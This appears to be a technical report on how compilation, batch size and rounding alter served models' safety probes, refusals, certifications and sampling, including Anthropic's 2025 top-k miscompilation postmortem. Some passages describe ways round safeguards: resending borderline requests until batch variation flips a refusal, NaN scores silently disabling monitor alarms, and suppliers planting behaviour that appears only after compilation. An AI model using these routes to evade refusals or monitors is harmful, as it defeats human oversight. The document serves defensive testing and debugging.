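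These rates may be higher for real safety monitors. Detecting deception or misuse is harder than detecting spam, so more examples are likely to fall near the decision boundary. The models were also small, and production servers often use batches larger than 16. Khatri didn't vary the compiler, but a correct compilation changes rounding in a similar way, so the results are a reasonable guide to its effects. They don't bound the damage a miscompilation could do.

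Attaching a probe can also change the compiled model. If the probe reads activations that would otherwise stay inside a fused kernel, returning them can change which operations the compiler fuses, so the team should test the model with the probe attached.

A change of number format can also disable a probe. In fp16, Gemma's activations exceeded the largest number the format can hold, and 80% of the stored tensors contained NaN. Khatri excluded these runs. In production, a monitor that raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold would not raise one when the score is NaN, because a comparison such as NaN > 0.5 is always false.

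### Refusals at different batch sizes

Many safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) compared the answers of three models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, to the same prompts at different batch sizes under greedy decoding. Automated scoring found changes on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary ones. Kadadekar then read 63 answers that appeared to have changed and judged only 17 of the changes to be real. In many of the others, the model had just reworded its refusal. This review lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%, but that figure depends on one person's judgement.

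A larger comparison of 15 models found that safety answers did not generally change more often than others. The rate of refusal changes ranged from 0 to 2.39%, again by automated scoring, with 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. Models whose text varied more with batch size tended to have more refusal changes (correlation 0.91), so counting changed texts is an easy first test.

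Kadadekar also reran 55 prompts whose scores had changed before. With standard vLLM, 22 changed again, but none did with batch-invariant kernels. The prompts were chosen for their instability, so 22 out of 55 isn't a typical rate. Even a low rate can matter when someone is trying to get past a refusal, because they can send a borderline request many times while the server's load varies and need only one attempt to succeed.

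### Labels that change on compilation

Chen and colleagues did vary the compiler, but on image classifiers rather than language models. They compiled 100 widely downloaded models from Hugging Face with torch.compile and looked for images that the original and compiled models labeled differently. To create such images, they adjusted the pixels of ordinary photographs until the original model's top two scores were almost equal, so that a tiny rounding difference could swap the two classes.

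Chen and colleagues found such images for 31 of the models. The true number may be higher, because they counted an image only if its label kept changing in at least 80% of trials when they replaced the less important pixels with random values.

Such images are rare in normal use. In a separate test of six ordinary classifiers, with three compilers on both CPU and GPU, the original and compiled models agreed on 99.94 to 100% of test images. The lowest agreement, about six changed labels in 10,000 images, was for a ResNet34 compiled with torch.compile for a GPU. That is far more than the one in 91,000 expected if fp32 score gaps were evenly spread. The ResNet34 chooses among 200 classes, which probably makes close scores more common.

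For most uses, these natural changes are a minor risk. The original model's top two scores were nearly tied on the images concerned, so its label was unreliable anyway. The changes also help an attacker little, because anyone who can alter an image until two scores tie can usually alter it slightly more and change the label in both builds. But Chen and colleagues show that someone who supplies a model can plant behaviour that appears only after compilation, so testing the uncompiled model isn't enough when the source is untrusted.

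### Robustness proofs and rounding

A robustness proof for a classifier guarantees that no input within a distance ε of a given input x gets a different label. One common method uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between two scores can change as the input changes. The label is safe if, for every other class,

gap at x > L × ε.

Suppose a model scores "7" 2.0 higher than "1" for an image of a handwritten 7, with L = 5 and ε = 0.3. The gap can shrink by at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so "7" stays at least 0.5 ahead. This proof is valid in exact arithmetic, but the deployed program rounds the results of its calculations.

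Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make a proof fail in practice by finding inputs that contradicted a verifier's claims of robustness. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier is right about the exact mathematical model, from practical soundness, where it is right about the deployed program. They prove that a verifier's bounds on a sum can be correct for one order of additions but miss the result of another. A practically sound verifier would therefore need to account for the deployed program's number format, its rounding rules and every order of additions it might use. A compiler can change all of these without changing the weights.

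Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested an existing certifier that had been formally verified and made no rounding errors in its own calculations. For each of three normally trained image models, Murray found 30 cases where the certifier declared an input safe but the fp32 network gave a nearby input a different label. The two inputs were at most about 0.000002 apart, far less than the usual ε values of 0.141 to 0.3 for these models. At the usual ε values, a search starting from ordinary test images found no false guarantees. The exact-arithmetic proofs therefore seem to hold in practice for these models, but only because the models' rounding errors happen to be small, which the certifier never checks.

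Increasing L wouldn't solve the problem. As two inputs get closer, L × ε shrinks towards zero, but rounding can still move a score by a fixed amount. Murray's own certifier subtracts the rounding errors separately and requires

gap at x − L × ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

where E₁ limits the error in the gap at x, and E₂ limits the error at any input within ε of it. If both are 0.01, the "7" above still has 0.48 to spare. A gap of 1.51 would pass the exact test but fail this one.

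The table shows the share of test images that each method could certify.

| Data set | Exact arithmetic | fp32 with rounding | fp32 with extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The extra measurements come from also running the network in fp64, which shows the actual size of its rounding errors and allows tighter limits. Checking an image takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop processor, after setup that takes seconds to minutes per model. GPUPoly, an older verifier that also accounts for fp32 rounding, certified almost nothing on four of the five image models Murray tried it on.

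Murray's limits hold for any order of additions within a layer, which removes one of Szász and colleagues' objections. But the method doesn't cover fused operators or hardware-specific kernels, so its guarantee doesn't automatically extend to a model compiled for a GPU.

It also certified nothing in fp16. The worst-case relative error of a long sum grows roughly as n × u, where n is the number of terms and u is the largest relative error of one rounding. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 0.0002 in fp32 but 1.5 in fp16, so the possible error in fp16 is larger than the sum of the terms' absolute values. Real accelerators often add fp16 products in fp32, which is much more accurate, but Murray leaves modelling this to future work.

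According to Murray, most other current verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, still assume exact arithmetic. The annual competition for verifiers does too. Its networks come in the ONNX format, which doesn't specify the order of operations.

Researchers can instead try to verify the program's source code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks written in C. One task concerns the function x / (|x| + 1), which never decreases in exact arithmetic. In fp32, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer on 11% of tasks and a wrong one on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. The largest network had only 170,000 parameters. Even a successful proof would apply to that C code, not to the kernels that torch.compile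 generates from the same model.

### What to recheck, and the cost

The simplest approach is to run the main safety tests on the production build, with its usual batch sizes and compiler settings. The uncompiled model is then needed only to investigate surprising results. If the tests were run on another build, the following checks show whether the results carry over.

| Check | What to run | Extra cost |
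|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The safety test at production batch sizes, plus ordinary prompts for comparison | One more test run, and someone to read the changed answers |
| Probe on prompts | The same prompts on both builds, comparing individual verdicts | One pass through each build, with no text generation |
| Probe on generated text | The same saved text on both builds, then newly generated text | The passes above, plus generation |
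| Classifier | A large test set, recording labels and the gap between the top two scores | One pass through each build |
| Robustness proof | A certifier that allows for rounding in the deployed format | Milliseconds per input for small fp32 networks |

The probe checks need a large sample. If one verdict in 1,300 changes, about 4,000 prompts are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. For a monitor with an alarm threshold, the team should also remeasure false alarms and missed cases, and make sure that NaN triggers an error.

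The direction of the changes can help find the cause. As with benchmark answers, rounding alone should change about as many probe verdicts one way as the other. A lopsided split is a reason to look for a miscompilation or a wrong setting, but it doesn't prove there is one. The changes in refusals that Kadadekar reported, for example, split 159 to 81 with no known fault.

If a probe's results vary because the generated text varies, Khatri suggests either batch-invariant decoding or passing the finished text through the model again in a repeatable way before probing it. The second option requires an extra pass over each answer but doesn't slow generation. However, it can't stop a harmful answer during generation. Teams that choose batch-invariant decoding should check whether it turns the compiler off, as vLLM's version sometimes does.

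The checks need repeating whenever the compiler version, GPU type, number format or maximum batch size changes. If the deployed model is also quantised, Kadadekar recommends testing the effect of quantisation first, because in related experiments it affected safety behaviour much more than batch size did.

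## Tracing a quality drop in production to the compiler

Operators often first hear from users that a served model has got worse, and users can describe the symptoms but not the cause. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes one such investigation in unusual detail. Three faults overlapped in Anthropic's Claude service in August and early September 2025, and only one was a miscompilation.

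| Fault | Dates in 2025 | Models | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | From 5 August, main fix on 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Some short requests went to servers set up for very long texts |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | A wrong server setting made some unlikely tokens likely |
| Top-k search | From 25 or 26 August, last known rollback on 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and perhaps Sonnet 4 | XLA miscompiled the search for the likeliest tokens |

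The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing. The second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and the symptoms differed between them, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

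Similar complaints can have nothing to do with the compiler. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a later case in which three changes to Anthropic's coding product each affected different users at different times. The API and the model weights were fine. An operator can check early whether the product is at fault by sending the same requests straight to the API.

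### How the likeliest token disappeared

Claude normally picks tokens by top-p sampling. The sampler takes the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and chooses among them at random. Anthropic's TPU servers used an operation called approximate top-k to find the most likely tokens quickly.

The problem began with rounding. The models computed token probabilities in bf16, but a TPU's vector processor works in fp32. According to the option definitions from OpenXLA, the project that maintains XLA, one compiler pass inserts many conversions from fp32 to bf16 and back. By default, the xla_allow_excess_precision setting lets XLA remove these conversions, which makes the results more accurate. But if XLA removes the rounding in one place and keeps it in another, two operations can use different values for what should be the same number.

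Suppose the token "the" has the highest score, 20.10 in fp32. One operation finds the highest score in bf16, which rounds it to 20.125. The next operation keeps only the tokens whose fp32 scores are at least 20.125, so it discards "the".

In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero (greedy decoding), and added a workaround. Its engineers later reproduced the problem in a small program, which they merged with a change on 11 August 2025. Anthropic now describes this as the expected behaviour of the XLA setting. It was therefore a case of numerical divergence, although dropping the most likely token is a serious fault in a sampler.

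On 26 August, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch in precision. The engineers thought they had dealt with the root cause, so they removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a miscompilation that made approximate top-k return completely wrong results in some cases.

An approximate search is supposed to miss some tokens, but never the likeliest one. The usual algorithm on TPUs divides the tokens into buckets, keeps the highest score in each bucket and sorts only those. A token is lost only if a higher-scoring one shares its bucket. With L buckets and tokens spread among them at random, the token ranked i survives with probability

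(1 − 1/L)^(i − 1).

For L = 500, the search always keeps the most likely token, and it keeps the second 99.8% of the time and the fiftieth about 91% of the time. On average, it finds about 95% of the top 50, which is also the default target in JAX. Anthropic had accepted the approximation because its errors should have mainly affected unlikely tokens.

Dropping the most likely token does far more damage. If that token has a probability of 95%, the sampler chooses from the remaining 5%, and a token that should appear 3% of the time appears 60% of the time.

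### Why the fault came and went

The miscompilation appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before and after the search, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic doesn't identify the faulty step inside XLA, but the way the compiler works makes this behaviour plausible. XLA compiles a separate program for each set of tensor shapes, which include the batch size, so a fault can appear at some batch sizes and not others. Neighbouring operations affect what XLA fuses with the search and how it lays out the data in memory. A debugging tool that reads an intermediate result can prevent a fusion and so remove the fault.

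Since batch sizes depend on traffic, a fault like this can also look like a deliberate cut in quality at busy times. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

Anthropic's engineers eventually wrote a small program that reproduced the top-k fault and sent it to the XLA team. The same program gave the right answer on a CPU. The JAX source code offers a simple explanation. Only TPUs use the fast approximate version of top-k. Other devices sort the whole list and take the first k entries, so a test on a CPU would never run the failing code.

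The engineers first saw the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled that model back on 4 September. On 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's incident log, listed two issues as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic added that the second issue had also affected Opus 3, and rolled that model back too. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. Before closing such an incident, an operator should check every other model that uses the same code.

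### What the evaluations missed

Before and during a release, Anthropic usually runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers do spot checks, and deploys to a small group first. These checks did not reveal the drop in quality that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. If one wrong token leads to an odd phrase, the model can still solve the problem, and a benchmark that grades only the final answer counts this as a success.

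The small share of affected requests made detection even harder. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of the questions in a 1,000-question benchmark correctly. If the routing fault affected 0.8% of the questions and made the model fail all of them, its score would drop by about 0.6 points. The standard error of the score is about 1.3 points, so the drop would be too small to tell apart from random variation. A benchmark run on a separate test server wouldn't include any misrouted requests.

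Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems. It also promised better tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy. To address the top-k fault, it worked with the XLA team on a compiler fix and switched to exact top-k, which was no longer much slower. It also moved some more operations to fp32. These changes made the service slightly less efficient and can affect which tokens fall just inside the top-p threshold, so a few users may need to adjust their settings.

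### Would better tests have caught it?

Theorem, a program verification company, argues that generated tests would have caught the bug. Theorem's *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* presents a method called fractional proof decomposition, which combines property-based testing with partial evaluation (working out in advance the parts of a program whose inputs are already known). Theorem says it generated its tests from a general description of top-k sampling, without using Anthropic's failing program.

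The claimed advantage is that the number of tries needed to find a bug grows with the logarithm of its rarity. If random inputs trigger a bug once in a million tries, a tester needs about three million tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. Suppose the bug requires 20 independent conditions, each true half the time. All 20 hold together about once in a million tries, but a tester who can examine each condition separately needs only a few tries for each, or perhaps a hundred in total. This works only if the tester can split the program in this way.

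A test for top-k can check that the result includes the highest score. Even the approximate version must include it, so the test doesn't need a tolerance. If XLA needs five seconds to compile the search for each batch size, trying every size from 1 to 256 takes about 21 minutes.

The fault depends on neighbouring operations, which is a bigger problem for Theorem's argument. A test of the search alone leaves those operations out, so the fault may not appear. But Anthropic reproduced the fault in a small program, so at least one isolated test could have found it if it ran on a TPU with the right shapes.

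Hindsight also makes the claim look stronger than it is. In a discussion of the article on the news site frontpage, one reader pointed out that it is easy to claim an improvement once you know one exists. Theorem knew which of the many operations in a serving system to test. Jason Gross, who had posted the article, acknowledged there that generic proof methods take exponentially more work as code grows, and that avoiding this requires a detailed understanding of the code. In a fairer trial, testers would have a fixed budget to find faults planted in a large system, without knowing where the faults were. Even without such a trial, there is a strong case for a quick test that top-k always returns the highest score.

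### Reproducing the failure

If an earlier build worked, the operator should move most users back to it immediately and keep a few servers on the faulty build for investigation. Those servers should keep running with the same chips, software and settings, because restarting or updating them may remove the evidence.

The next step is to make the failure repeatable. Engineers save the exact input tokens, weights, random seeds and compiler settings, along with the other requests in the batch. Replaying a request alone changes the batch size, so the failure may not recur even if the complaint was right. If privacy rules keep engineers from seeing the original prompt, they can send artificial prompts with the same lengths and batch sizes.

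An odd token alone is weak evidence of a fault, because a sampler sometimes picks unlikely tokens. Recording the token scores and the candidates the sampler chose from gives better evidence. If the highest-scoring token isn't among the candidates, there is a fault regardless of the random seed.

The engineer then compares the compiled model with eager execution on the same inputs, allowing for harmless rounding differences. JAX passes each operation through XLA even when a user turns off whole-program compilation, so the "uncompiled" run may contain the same broken top-k. A plain sort, written separately, is a safer reference for that operation. If the reference runs on a CPU, a mismatch could also come from a defective accelerator, so the engineer should repeat the compiled run on another chip.

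### Switching off parts of the compiler

When only the compiled model fails, the engineer can turn on the compiler's stages one by one. PyTorch has four backends for this, each running more of torch.compile than the one before.

| Backend | Stages it runs | What to suspect if it is the first to fail |
|---|---|---|
| eager | Graph capture | Lost Python code or a missing guard |
| aot_eager | Capture and AOTAutograd | The backward graph or in-place changes |
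| aot_eager_decomp_partition | The same, plus operator decompositions and graph partitioning | A faulty decomposition |
| inductor | The full compiler | A rewrite, fusion or generated kernel |

PyTorch's CompilerBisector automates the search. According to its source code, it first finds the earliest backend that fails, then turns off that backend's parts one at a time. Some parts act many times in one compilation, for instance once for every operation they translate. For these, the tool repeatedly halves the range of actions to find the one that triggers the failure. With 1,000 actions, it allows the first 500 and runs the test. If the test passes, the trigger is among the other 500. Finding it takes about ten runs in total.

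The user has to supply a test that returns "good" or "bad". PyTorch's *test_compiler_bisector.py*, for example, deliberately gives a random-number operation a faulty decomposition. Its test function clears the compiler's stored state, runs the compiled code on a tensor of 409,600 elements and checks the output for NaN. The bisector correctly stops at the aot_eager_decomp_partition backend.

Clearing the stored state prevents PyTorch from reusing code from the previous trial. But if a bug depends on earlier calls, the test must then repeat the whole series of calls to reproduce it.

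When a fault is intermittent, a faulty build can pass by chance, which makes the bisection tool discard the half that contains the trigger. If a faulty build fails in only 10% of runs, the engineer needs around 50 runs at each step to have about a 95% chance of identifying ten faulty builds correctly.

XLA has similar controls. OpenXLA's option definitions include settings that disable chosen passes, save the program before and after each pass, and save a program with its inputs. An older version in TensorFlow also has "compiler fuel", a limit on how many changes a pass may make, which lets an engineer find the one change that triggers a failure. Turning off every pass is a poor test because some passes are necessary for correct results, so a new failure may come from their absence.

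Another useful test is to run the model once with xla_allow_excess_precision turned off. If the failure disappears, differences in precision are a likely cause. This isn't proof, because the setting also changes which operations surround the faulty one.

On NVIDIA GPUs, another XLA option runs NVIDIA's ptxas compiler without optimisation. If this removes the failure, ptxas may be at fault, although slower code can also hide a race between threads. Lebar notes that he could fix critical bugs in the open-source LLVM himself, but ptxas is closed-source, so its users have to find a workaround or wait for NVIDIA to fix the bug.

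A bisection finds the change that makes a fault visible, but the fault itself may be elsewhere. If Anthropic's engineers had bisected their own code changes, they would have ended at the August rewrite that removed the workaround. Restoring the workaround would have stopped the symptoms but left the miscompilation in XLA.

### Finding the first wrong tensor

Once the engineer knows which stage is involved, they look for the first tensor that differs from the reference, as OpGuard does for training runs. Small differences may appear well before the real error, so the engineer looks for a difference that rounding can't explain, such as a missing top token or a row in the wrong place.

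Returning extra tensors from a compiled model can make the fault disappear, as Anthropic found with its debugging tools. A correct result with extra outputs therefore doesn't show that the suspected operations work correctly without them. The engineer can instead save the compiler's generated code from the failing run, which PyTorch does when TORCH_COMPILE_DEBUG is set to 1, and study that code outside the model. The engineer can also add one extra output at a time. If the failure disappears only when the compiler has to write out a particular tensor, the fusion around that tensor is a likely cause.

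PyTorch's minifier then tries to shrink the failing graph. The debugging guide on SkillsMP gives a command for compiler crashes that sets TORCHDYNAMO_REPRO_LEVEL to 2. Finding a silently wrong output requires level 4, which also compares accuracy. The minifier may produce a smaller graph that fails for a different reason, such as a harmless rounding difference, so the engineer should define the failure as narrowly as possible.

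A small example that correctly reproduces a failure may explain only part of the problem. Anthropic's August reproducer showed a real way for the most likely token to disappear, so the engineers reasonably thought they had found the cause. But approximate top-k could also make it disappear. Before removing a workaround, a team should run the original failing requests without it, at every production batch size.

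### Rollback, regression tests and live monitoring

A rollback shows whether a release is connected with a fault, but it often changes several things at once. It may restore a workaround, change the batch sizes or move requests to different servers. When faults overlap, a rollback may fix one while many complaints continue, so it can look like a failure. Comparing the old and new builds on the same requests at the same time avoids some of this confusion.

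The team should turn the small failing case into a regression test, and confirm that it fails on the faulty build and passes on the fixed one. The test has to run on the same kind of chip as production. For the Claude fault, it should cover many batch sizes and test both top-k alone and the full sampling code, since either test could miss a fault that the other catches.

Live monitoring can catch faults that no test anticipated. Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters in outputs before deployment. This could catch the second of its three faults, but not a fluent wrong answer. Average quality scores can also miss faults. If 1% of normal requests and 10% of misrouted ones produce bad answers, misrouting 0.8% of traffic raises the overall rate only from 1% to 1.07%. Grouping results by model, server, chip, batch size and software version would show the 10% rate directly.

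An operator can also check the sampler by sending test prompts through production, then running the finished texts through an uncompiled copy of the model with the same temperature and top-p settings. The copy gives the probability of every candidate token at each position. Where it gives a token a probability of 95%, the server should have picked that token about 95% of the time. If a fault drops the likeliest token once in 100 times, the share falls to about 94%. A sample of 5,000 such positions, which a few long answers may supply, has a standard error of 0.3 points, so it would usually reveal the drop. This check would miss a fault that occurs only in batches the test prompts never join.

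Customers can see much less, but some APIs return log-probabilities, and these reveal the number format. A log-probability is a logit minus a constant that is the same for every token. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues search for the constant that turns the returned values back into numbers a given format can hold. With 20 values from one request, they could reliably tell fp32, bf16, fp16 and an 8-bit format apart. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4 used fp32 logits and the later GPT-4o used bf16. A customer who repeats this test regularly could notice an unannounced change of precision. The test wouldn't have revealed the top-k fault, which could drop a token without changing the format of the scores.
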